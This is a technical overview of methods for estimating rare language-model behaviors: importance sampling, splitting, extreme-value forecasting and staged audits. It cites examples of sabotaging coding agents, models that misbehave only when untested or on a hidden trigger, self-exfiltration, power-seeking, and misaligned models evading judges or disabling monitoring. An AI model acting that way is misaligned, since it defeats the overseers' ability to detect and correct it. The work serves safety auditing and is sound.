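If no prompt makes a behavior frequent, auditors have to measure its low rate directly. The simplest way is to sample thousands of answers to the same prompt. Newer methods need far fewer answers, but many require access to the model's internals. Researchers can also check these methods' estimates only at rates that ordinary sampling can measure.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

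Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 requests for harmful help, such as writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety training. Each model first gave one "greedy" answer per request, picking the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) at every step. It then gave 10,000 answers, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

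| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers per request also changed which model looked safer. With few answers, the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but after 1,000 answers per request, it had given harmful answers to more requests than Qwen.

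The last column shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer, not how often the models give harmful answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, that share is 74%. Its average rate of harmful answers over all answers could be anywhere from 0.0074%, if each of those requests produced exactly one harmful answer in 10,000, to 74%, if each produced only harmful answers. The share can only rise as the number of attempts grows.

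The most useful quantity to measure depends on the threat. Someone who wants dangerous instructions can repeat a request until the model complies, so the share of requests that succeed at least once is informative. A user whose coding agent might sabotage a task usually runs the task once, so the average rate describes that risk better.

### Sampling from a less safe model

The experiment used 3.13 million answers per model, and for most requests nearly all of them were harmless. Importance sampling avoids much of this waste. Auditors draw answers from a different model that shows the behavior more often, then correct the estimate for the difference between the two models.

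Let p(x) be the probability that the target model gives answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge flags the answer and 0 otherwise. The true rate is the total probability of all flagged answers:

rate = sum over all x of p(x) × h(x)

Now let q(x) be the probability of the same answer under the sampling model. Auditors draw n answers from this model and count each flagged answer as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

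estimate = (1/n) × sum over the n draws of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

To see that this is right on average, multiply the value of each possible answer by its chance of being drawn, which is q(x):

average estimate = sum over all x of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) = sum over all x of p(x) × h(x)

The q(x) cancels and leaves the true rate, so the estimate is unbiased. This works with any sampling model that can produce every harmful answer the target can produce.

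Suppose that a target has only three possible answers to a coding task:

| Answer | Probability under the target | Probability under the sampling model | Weight, p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude sabotage | 0.02% | 20% | 0.001 |
| Subtle sabotage | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 |
| Honest work | 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 |

The true rate of sabotage is 0.1%. In 100 draws from the sampling model, auditors would expect 20 crude cases and 40 subtle ones, so the estimate would be:

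(20 × 0.001 + 40 × 0.002) / 100 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Its standard error is about 0.009 percentage points. Ordinary sampling would need about 125,000 answers for the same precision.

The best possible sampling model would give only harmful answers, in the same relative proportions as the target model gives them. Every weight would then equal the true rate of harmful answers, so a single draw would be enough to measure it. But building such a model exactly requires knowing the probabilities that the auditors want to estimate.

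### When the sampling model misbehaves differently

Suppose instead that the sampling model commits crude sabotage in 50% of its answers and subtle sabotage in only 0.01%. The weights become 0.0004 and 8. In 99% of audits with 100 draws, no subtle case appears, and the estimate is about 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. In nearly all the others, one subtle case appears and raises the estimate to about 8%. The estimates still average 0.1%, so the method is unbiased, but it is badly wrong in every audit.

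The standard error, which is the usual check, doesn't reveal the problem. An audit that sampled no subtle cases would report a standard error of about 0.002 percentage points, because all the flagged answers in its sample had the same small weight. Missing subtle cases is a serious risk in audits for deception or sabotage, since a model altered to misbehave may do so more crudely than the target would.

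Long answers make the weights more extreme. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences between the models multiply. If the target model were 1% more likely than the sampling model to choose each of 500 tokens, the weight for the whole answer would be about 145.

Angell and colleagues therefore tried to keep their sampling model close to the target. They shifted the target's internal activity by an adjustable amount to make it less likely to refuse. They could also blend the altered model's token probabilities with the target's, or switch back to the target after the first part of an answer. After the switch, the sampling model is identical to the target, so the weight stops changing. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to find the settings expected to give the least variable estimates, then applied those settings to every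 request.

With 1,000 answers per request, most estimates agreed closely with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

They also tested flattery and invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each because the rates on typical harmless prompts would have been too low to check. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

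That difficulty also affects the main result. At a rate of one in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary answers used as the reference contain only one harmful answer on average. Finding one is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests for which the reference contained no harmful answers. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of five in a trillion for Phi-4, which is too low to confirm with any feasible number of ordinary samples.

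### Reaching a rare event in steps

Another approach divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Each of the three steps is common enough to measure with a modest sample. The hard part is getting enough prompts that have passed the earlier steps.

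*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measures very small probabilities with a method called RARETRAP. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe answers. The least severe of these answers sets the first threshold. RARETRAP then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts and keeps a changed prompt only if its answer still passes the threshold. Another 900 queries bring the group back to 1,000 prompts, all with answers that pass the threshold, and the process repeats.

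For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a high reasoning setting, the researchers estimated the chance of an answer at least 20,000 tokens long:

| Step | Length reached | Share of the current group | Estimated probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 tokens | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1,719 tokens | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 8,118 tokens | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 20,000 tokens | 33.5% | 0.0335% |

This took 3,700 queries. The same number of ordinary random prompts would produce about one answer of that length on average. If the prompts in each group were independent, the final estimate would have a standard error of about 17% of its value, and ordinary sampling would need about 103,000 queries to match it. The real error is probably larger, because most prompts in the later groups are variations on a few earlier ones.

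RARETRAP measured two behaviors, excessively long answers and repetitive ones. Neither involves deception, and both have a natural scale. An answer can be halfway to 20,000 tokens, but a yes-or-no judgment about whether a model lied has no intermediate values. To use the method for lying, auditors would need a graded score that rises as the model gets closer to lying.

The estimates also don't describe ordinary use. RARETRAP generates each prompt by converting 200 random numbers into 40 tokens with the help of a small separate model. These prompts are unlikely to resemble what users write, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the small model changes the prompts and can change the estimate drastically. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated chance of severe repetition was 5.0% with one small model and 0.09% with another. Eshra and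 colleagues therefore describe their figures as controlled reference measures for comparing models on the same prompts.

RARETRAP's estimates have had only limited checks. In four settings where ordinary sampling was practical, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

### Splitting an answer while the model writes it

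The same idea works for a single fixed prompt if auditors divide the answer into stages. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers at once and pause them at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare behavior and drop some of the others. Every token still comes from the target model, so there is no second model that could behave differently.

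Copying promising answers must not inflate the estimated rate of the behavior, so the copies share the weight of the answers they replace. Suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 1%, and four look promising. Auditors might continue with 50 copies of the promising answers and 50 of the rest. The 50 promising copies share the original 4%, so each has a weight of 0.08%. If ten of them end in the behavior and none of the other answers do, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.08%, or 0.8%.

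The estimate is unbiased no matter how auditors group the partial answers, but a poor grouping makes it useless. In one test on a small story-writing model, the estimate was zero in 91% of runs when the answers were grouped at random. The best versions grouped the answers first by the model's internal activity and later by a score for how toxic the text had become.

Liu and colleagues also retested the estimator of Angell and colleagues on requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Both methods had a budget of 1,024 samples, and the table shows averages over five runs:

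| Type of harm | Rate in 10,000 ordinary answers | Estimator of Angell and colleagues | Weighted Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

The older estimator's results were too low for two types of harm and more than double the correct value for the third. However, harmful answers were fairly common in this test, and 1,024 ordinary answers would contain about 27, 39 and three of them for the three types. For disinformation, the altered model gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time, slightly less often than Llama itself, so importance sampling was unlikely to help. The test gives reason to be careful with badly matched sampling models, but it provides little evidence about rates near one in 10,000.

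The event was much rarer on the story-writing model, at about one in 81,000. Over 40 runs, the average estimate from one version of Weighted Ensemble was within 1% of that figure. This overstates the method's precision, because the reference figure came from only 13 sightings in about a million stories, and estimates from single runs were typically off by more than the rate being measured. Liu and colleagues calculate that the best versions were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, a much smaller gain than 10 to 20 times.

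### Once in a hundred trillion

The estimates of the smallest probabilities come from methods that physicists developed for events such as sudden changes of state in a material. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives a general framework for applying these methods to language models. The paper demonstrates the framework by estimating how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes simple children's stories, produces text that is extremely hard to read.

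Their procedure takes a completed story, cuts it at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favors harder text. Repeating this thousands of times produces a collection of unusually difficult stories. The researchers did this with several strengths of bias toward harder text and several toward easier text, so that neighboring collections overlapped in difficulty. They then used the overlaps to work out how common each level of difficulty is without the bias.

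*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* compares about eight million completions from biased sampling with about four million ordinary ones that took a similar amount of computation. The ordinary sample had few or no examples in the extremes, while the biased samples covered them well. According to the paper's conference summary, some of the outputs have properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion samples.

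No one could verify that figure by ordinary sampling. Dorman and colleagues instead compared their results with those from half as many steps, and found that some estimates in the extremes changed by nearly their full value. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. That may be enough for an auditor who needs to know whether a rate is above or below one in a million.

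Many of the hardest texts repeated a syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned them fairly high probabilities even though its training stories contained nothing like them. Reading difficulty, like length, has a natural scale, but some properties are entirely absent from most outputs. For these, Dorman and colleagues say researchers would need to construct a smoothly varying substitute that tracks the property closely.

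### Estimating a behavior without seeing it

All these methods have to produce examples of the behavior. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) asked whether that is necessary. Their paper started this line of research. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which adapts another splitting method from physics, credits them with formalizing the problem for language models.

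Wu and Hilton fixed how the model chooses its answer and varied the input. They drew random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of computer code or Spanish word fragments, and asked how often small models with one, two or four layers would choose a particular token next. To establish the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate them.

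Two of the methods used importance sampling, with a search for inputs that make the chosen token more likely. Another method works from a sample of ordinary inputs and does not need to find one that makes the token more likely. It records the model's internal state for each input, splits each state into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. It then counts how many combinations would produce the token. A sample of 65,536 inputs gives about 4.3 billion artificial states, enough to detect an event that occurs once in a billion.

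Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton describe a case in which any search for inputs that produce the behavior would fail. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input, it is practically impossible to find an input that gives a particular code. The probability of that code is still easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Similarly, a deceptive model might behave well except when it recognizes signs that it is no longer being tested, and auditors might never find those signs. Methods that don't rely on finding examples could matter most in such cases, though so far they have worked only for single tokens in very small models.

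Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in the post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, instead extrapolate from models that give harmful answers more often. They created a series of models between Qwen 3 4B and a version of it that rarely refuses requests by blending the scores that the two give each possible next token. Once the rate of harmful answers was below 50%, its logarithm fell in roughly a straight line along the series toward the original model. They measured the rate where harmful answers were common and extended the line to the original model.

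For example, if harmful answers occur 10% of the time when the original model makes up 60% of the blend, and 1% of the time at 70%, extending the line gives a rate of 0.001% at 100%. A small error in the slope has a large effect over this distance. If the line falls 10% too slowly beyond the 1% point, the predicted rate will be about twice as high as it should be.

The post's headline result is that the method needs up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to sort harmful requests by whether they would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. The researchers started with 200 harmful requests and tested both methods on those that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. A method can sort requests well even if every rate it predicts is ten times too high, so this result doesn't show that the predicted rates are accurate.

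The new method also did better than importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri drew their importance samples directly from the altered model. Angell and colleagues had tuned their sampling model to stay close to the target, which might have worked better. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that they only observed the straight line in their experiments and that it may not hold in other settings.

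### Access, judges and undefined behaviors

A developer can apply any of these methods to its own models, but an outside auditor often can't. Importance sampling requires the probability of each token under both models, and Angell and colleagues also needed the target's weights to build the altered version. Pernice and Aranguri's method requires a less safe variant and the scores of both models. RARETRAP requires only the model's answers. Dorman and colleagues' basic method also works without token probabilities, if the model can continue a text from where the auditor cuts it.

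False alarms from the judge affect these measurements too. In the brute-force experiment, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. In importance sampling, a false alarm can have a large weight. Honest work in the coding example above has a weight of 2.5, so wrongly flagging one honest answer among 100 draws would raise the estimate from 0.1% to about 2.6%. Auditors should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights first. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that evade detection.

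A precise estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to a slightly different prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the 313 requests in 25 ways each; it refused to reword the other four. The rewordings generally kept the harmful meaning and weren't designed to trick the target. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. In a check with 100 ordinary answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimates.

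Finally, all of these methods need a definition of the behavior before they can measure it. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when that definition changes afterwards. They estimated how often the small model wrote highly toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. Angell and colleagues' estimator was within about 3% of the reference under the original definition but 58% too low under the broadest one. Its sampling model had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted. The better versions of Weighted Ensemble stayed within about 2% because they still sampled from the original model.

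Even those versions can count only behavior that the new definition describes. If nobody has thought to check whether a coding agent switches off monitoring, a method that concentrates on false test results will not measure it, however small a probability the method can estimate.

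## Forecasting deployment risk from a small test

Even if a test measured the exact failure rate for every query it included, it could miss failures on other queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical chat model that would probably give help it should refuse, but only in response to one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of including no such prompt, while a deployment that receives ten billion prompts would get about a hundred of them.

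*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating how risky the worst deployment queries will be by measuring how quickly risk rises among the worst test queries and assuming that the trend continues. Anthropic's short summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

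### The elicitation probability of a query

A single answer shows only whether the behavior occurred that time. Jones and colleagues instead use a query's elicitation probability, the probability that an answer to that query shows the behavior. Two queries that both produced a refusal may have elicitation probabilities of one in 100 and one in a billion, and this difference makes a forecast possible even when no failures have been observed.

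They estimated this probability in three ways:

- They wrote one specific harmful sentence and calculated the probability that the model would give exactly that answer. This takes only a single run of the model.
- They calculated the probability of one informative keyword in that sentence, given the query and the words before it. This is just as cheap, but it represents an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer.
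- They sampled many answers and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. This is closest to the real risk but costs far more. With 100 answers per query, the smallest estimate above zero is 1%.

The elicitation probabilities are used to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of the n queries once.

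### Why the highest scores should form a line

Elicitation probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude, so Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −1.53 for 1% and 0.37 for 50%.

The forecast rests on a result from extreme value theory, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Take the highest of n independent draws from one distribution, and let n grow. If this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a stable distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to a Gumbel distribution. The share of values above x in a Gumbel distribution is:

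S(x) = 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β)

Here μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, ε is tiny, and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε. Taking logarithms gives ln S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues therefore fit:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit the line by least squares to the ten highest test scores. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

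ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come independently from the same distribution, and that the ten highest test scores lie on the same line as the highest deployment scores. The theorem guarantees neither assumption. For the Gumbel family in particular, Jones and colleagues offer only an intuition, based on an analogy with the regular way models improve with more training.

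Scores in the Gumbel family don't always produce a straight line, either. Scores that follow a bell curve belong to the family, but as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, the logarithm of their tail bends. A line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels of a bell curve puts the one-in-100,000 level at 4.62 standard deviations above the average. The true figure is 4.26, so a forecast from such scores would be too high.

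### From 1,000 queries to 100,000

Suppose auditors test 1,000 queries for help with sabotage. The riskiest query has an elicitation probability of about 0.01%, and the tenth riskiest about 0.0001%. These correspond roughly to the levels that one query in 1,000 and one in 100 exceed. If the fitted line passes through both points, a is −5.68 and b is −19.5, so the forecast for 100,000 queries is:

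ψ(100,000) = −(11.5 − 19.5)/(−5.68) ≈ −1.41

Converting back gives p = e^(−e^1.41), or about 1.7%.

| Share of queries above this level | Score | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Test |
| One in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| One in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.22% | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.41 to the score. If the line holds for even rarer queries, 100,000 queries with one answer each have about a 12% chance of producing at least one act of sabotage. The 1,000-query test, with one answer each, would have had only about a 0.1% chance of producing one.

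Small changes to the line greatly change the forecast. If the line passed through 0.005% at the one-in-1,000 level, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.6%, and if it passed through 0.02%, the forecast would be 3.9%. The original line gives 45% for a billion queries, and with enough queries it approaches 100% for any model. Even a model that would refuse every query would get a forecast of eventual failure if its highest test scores differed from one another.

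### How accurate the misuse forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments for worst-query risk had 10,000 to 90,000.

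The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The last two rows come from a separate experiment on misaligned choices.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
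| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behavior frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

In the best-known result, 86% of misuse forecasts made from 900 queries came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk over 90,000 queries. Only one split of that size fits into 100,000 queries, so with 19 substances and four models, the 86% figure is probably based on about 76 forecasts.

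Across all sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Many of those misses may have mattered little in practice, because most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute errors were below two percentage points. But a developer who relies on one forecast cannot tell whether it is among the 28%, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work.

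They also ran a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, using substances for which none of the first 100 queries had an elicitation probability of 50% or more. The forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst deployment query would be as risky as the worst test query gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. This was an easier problem than forecasting a one-in-a-million risk, because the deployments contained at most 10,000 queries and the probabilities were high enough to measure with a few hundred answers.

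### Power-seeking and the direction of errors

The second experiment covered power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself or important information to somewhere outside its developer's control. The researchers varied the system prompt, the instructions a business gives a model before users interact with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, the researchers measured how likely the same model was to choose the misaligned answer to 107 two-choice questions. In one question, the model had to say whether it would rather create a government agency's new policies or analyze data for its existing ones.

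For the worst system prompt, the average error over the three behaviors was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. A developer most needs a forecast when no tested prompt has made the misaligned answer more likely than not. In those cases, the error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged over random sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended tasks.

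The forecasts tended to be too high. They fell below the true worst-query risk in 34% of the misuse cases and 24% of the cases on individual misaligned choices, while the baseline fell below it in 72% and more than 90%. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% they would expect from an unbiased method, but the forecasts' upward bias is probably larger than that comparison suggests. The method forecasts the level that one query in n exceeds, and at least one of n queries exceeds that level 63% of the time, so even a perfect forecast would fall below the true maximum in 63% of deployments.

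Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of the bias to the way the line is fitted. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that one query in 1,001 exceeds. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, however, the figure is one in 1,780. For the tenth-highest score, the discrepancy is only about 5%. The line therefore rises too steeply, and the forecast is usually too high when it uses ten points and the tail really is straight. This error is on the cautious side, but its size depends on the sizes of the test and deployment sets and on the shape of the tail, so it isn't a dependable safety margin.

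### Replacing the hand-written sentence

Most of these forecasts concern one hand-written sentence per substance, so they would miss the same instructions given in different words. Angell and colleagues criticize this reliance on handcrafted proxies. Their own query-level estimates use importance sampling and count any answer that a judge considers harmful.

They use these estimates to forecast whether any of n new queries will have an elicitation probability above a threshold, τ. If F(τ) is the share of queries at or below the threshold, then:

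chance that at least one of n queries exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)^n

If 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability above 10%, a sample of 100 new queries has a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

To check this, Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests to a test set and 70% to a deployment set. The forecasts closely followed the results at several thresholds. But each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request in the deployment set also had rewordings in the test set. The deployment set was also only a little more than twice as large as the test set.

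The calculation doesn't extrapolate either. It takes F(τ) directly from the test queries, so if none of them exceeds the threshold, the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with the line-fitting method, which would remove this limit. Doing so would need care, because the ten highest estimates will tend to include queries whose risk the sampling overstated by chance.

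Angell and colleagues also say that query-level estimates can predict average harm on new queries, but their experiment tests only the worst case. The average may be no easier to forecast. In the sabotage example, about nine-tenths of the expected cases come from the riskiest one in 1,000 queries. A test of 1,000 queries contains about one of these, so it would usually underestimate the average.

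### Queries that the test doesn't contain

The method has also underestimated risk outside the original experiments. Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts from the same set.

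One possible cause is a tail that rises faster than a straight line. Another is a kind of query too rare to appear in the test. The AuditBench model that favors people who say they work at Anthropic is a good example. If one query in 10,000 contains this trigger, the chance that a test of 1,000 queries misses it while a deployment of 100,000 includes it is:

0.9999^1,000 × (1 − 0.9999^100,000) ≈ 90%

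The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary queries, where the model behaves normally. The line could fit them perfectly and still give no warning. A better curve would not help, because scores on ordinary queries may contain no information about what the model does when it sees the trigger.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold. However, the training required examples of the rare attacks. An early version without safeguards also improved the forecast by making the model worse, and the highest probability of revealing a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers then limited the training to changes that would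 lower a prompt's risk.

A shift in what users ask causes the same kind of error. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types, the squared error before training rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that two sets of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases, because a tiny share of dangerous queries barely affects those measures.

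Auditors can allow for a shift if they can put an upper limit on its size. If they are confident that deployment queries are at most ten times as likely as test queries to exceed any high level of risk, they can cover the shift by forecasting for ten times as many queries. In the sabotage example, forecasting for one million queries instead of 100,000 raises the forecast worst-query risk from 1.7% to 6.5%. But auditors have to justify the factor of ten, and no factor is large enough if the test leaves out the trigger entirely.

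Users who adapt are harder to account for in a forecast. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers don't learn from the model's answers. A real attacker who finds a query with a 1.7% chance of success can send it 100 times, for an 81% chance of at least one success, and then share the query with others. Attackers can also reword a request until it works, since even innocent rewording can greatly raise the risk. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as real queries arrive, which would let developers notice some of these changes. Deployment simulation can also make the test more realistic by using conversations like those the model will have in real use.

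### Whether the line describes the model or the queries

A critic could object that the fitted line describes the query set, and Jones and colleagues' own results give this objection some support. They compared queries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, Sonnet's queries had a higher worst-query risk, which also rose faster with the number of queries, so the forecast depended on which model wrote the queries. For the same reason, Eshra and colleagues treat a tail probability as a joint property of the model and the prompt distribution.

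Schwarzer and Niekum emphasize that, once the queries and the scoring rule are fixed, the shape of the tail depends on the model, and the training they applied changed that shape. Auditors can therefore use the line to compare two models on the same queries, but they can use it to forecast deployment risk only if the test queries represent what users will send. They can check how much the line depends on the query set by fitting separate lines to queries from several independent sources. Eshra and colleagues argue that a well-aligned model should keep severe behavior rare under every prompt distribution, so one steep line would be enough reason to investigate.

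The line's shape may also come from the scoring tool. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) fitted a tail to toxicity scores for answers from Mistral-Nemo, a language model. The scoring tool gave a wide range of very toxic answers nearly the same score, just below its maximum of 1, so the tail appeared to end abruptly. Elicitation probabilities don't have this particular problem, because the transformed score has no upper limit. But auditors who use a judge's severity score instead should check whether the highest scores bunch together just below the maximum before they fit a line to them.

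## Rates in staged scenarios and in realistic use

A behavior's measured rate depends on the prompts. Some auditors stage scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, which can make a rare behavior visible within a few hundred runs. But the rate in those scenarios can't be used as the behavior's prevalence, which is its rate in ordinary use. To estimate prevalence, auditors need prompts like the ones users send.

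### Provoked rates and prevalence

Suppose that situations like the staged ones make up a share w of real conversations. Then:

prevalence = w × (rate in those situations) + (1 − w) × (rate in all others)

Model A might sabotage 40% of staged tasks and model B 10%. If situations like the staged ones arise in one conversation in 100,000, and the sabotage rates in all other conversations are 0.01% for A and 0.02% for B, then the overall rates in use are about 0.010% for A and 0.020% for B. B therefore commits sabotage about twice as often as A in use, even though A's rate in the audit is four times B's. Auditors who stage scenarios usually know neither how often such situations arise in use nor the sabotage rate in other situations.

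Similar reversals occur in real data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argue that most tests before release give limited evidence about how often a behavior will occur afterwards. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, compared ChatGPT's real traffic with Challenging Prompts, a test set of user prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. These are some of the rates Williams and colleagues report for successive models:

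| Disallowed content | Models | Rate on Challenging Prompts | Cases per 100,000 responses in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| Sexual content | GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| Hate | GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the provoked rate of violent wrongdoing more than doubled, while the rate in use fell by almost half. A fixed conversion factor could not have predicted the rate in use from the provoked rate for both models, because the provoked rate was about 50 times the rate in use for GPT-5 and about 210 times for GPT-5.1. Users' requests may also have changed between releases, so differences between the models may not explain the whole change.

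### What five runs per scenario can distinguish

In the first published Petri run, each of five auditor models acted out each of the 111 seed instructions once with every target model. Anthropic then had five judge models score every transcript from 1 to 10 on each dimension, rescaled the scores from 0 to 1, and published averages with 95% intervals.

The 2,775 scores per target and dimension came from only 555 transcripts, so an interval calculated as if the scores were independent would be much too narrow.

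Suppose auditors compare two models on a single scenario, using five runs of each, and record only whether the model misbehaved in each run. If one model never misbehaves and the other does so three times, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.17. If the second model misbehaves four times, the p-value is 0.048. To have an 80% chance of a significant result against a model that never misbehaves, the other model would have to misbehave in about 83% of runs.

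With a Bonferroni correction for all 111 scenarios, the difference between a model that shows a behavior in none of five runs and one that shows it in all five is not significant. Significance would require at least eight runs per model in each scenario. Anthropic used 181 seed instructions but only two auditors for Petri 2.0. With two runs per model in each scenario, the most extreme result possible has a p-value of 0.33.

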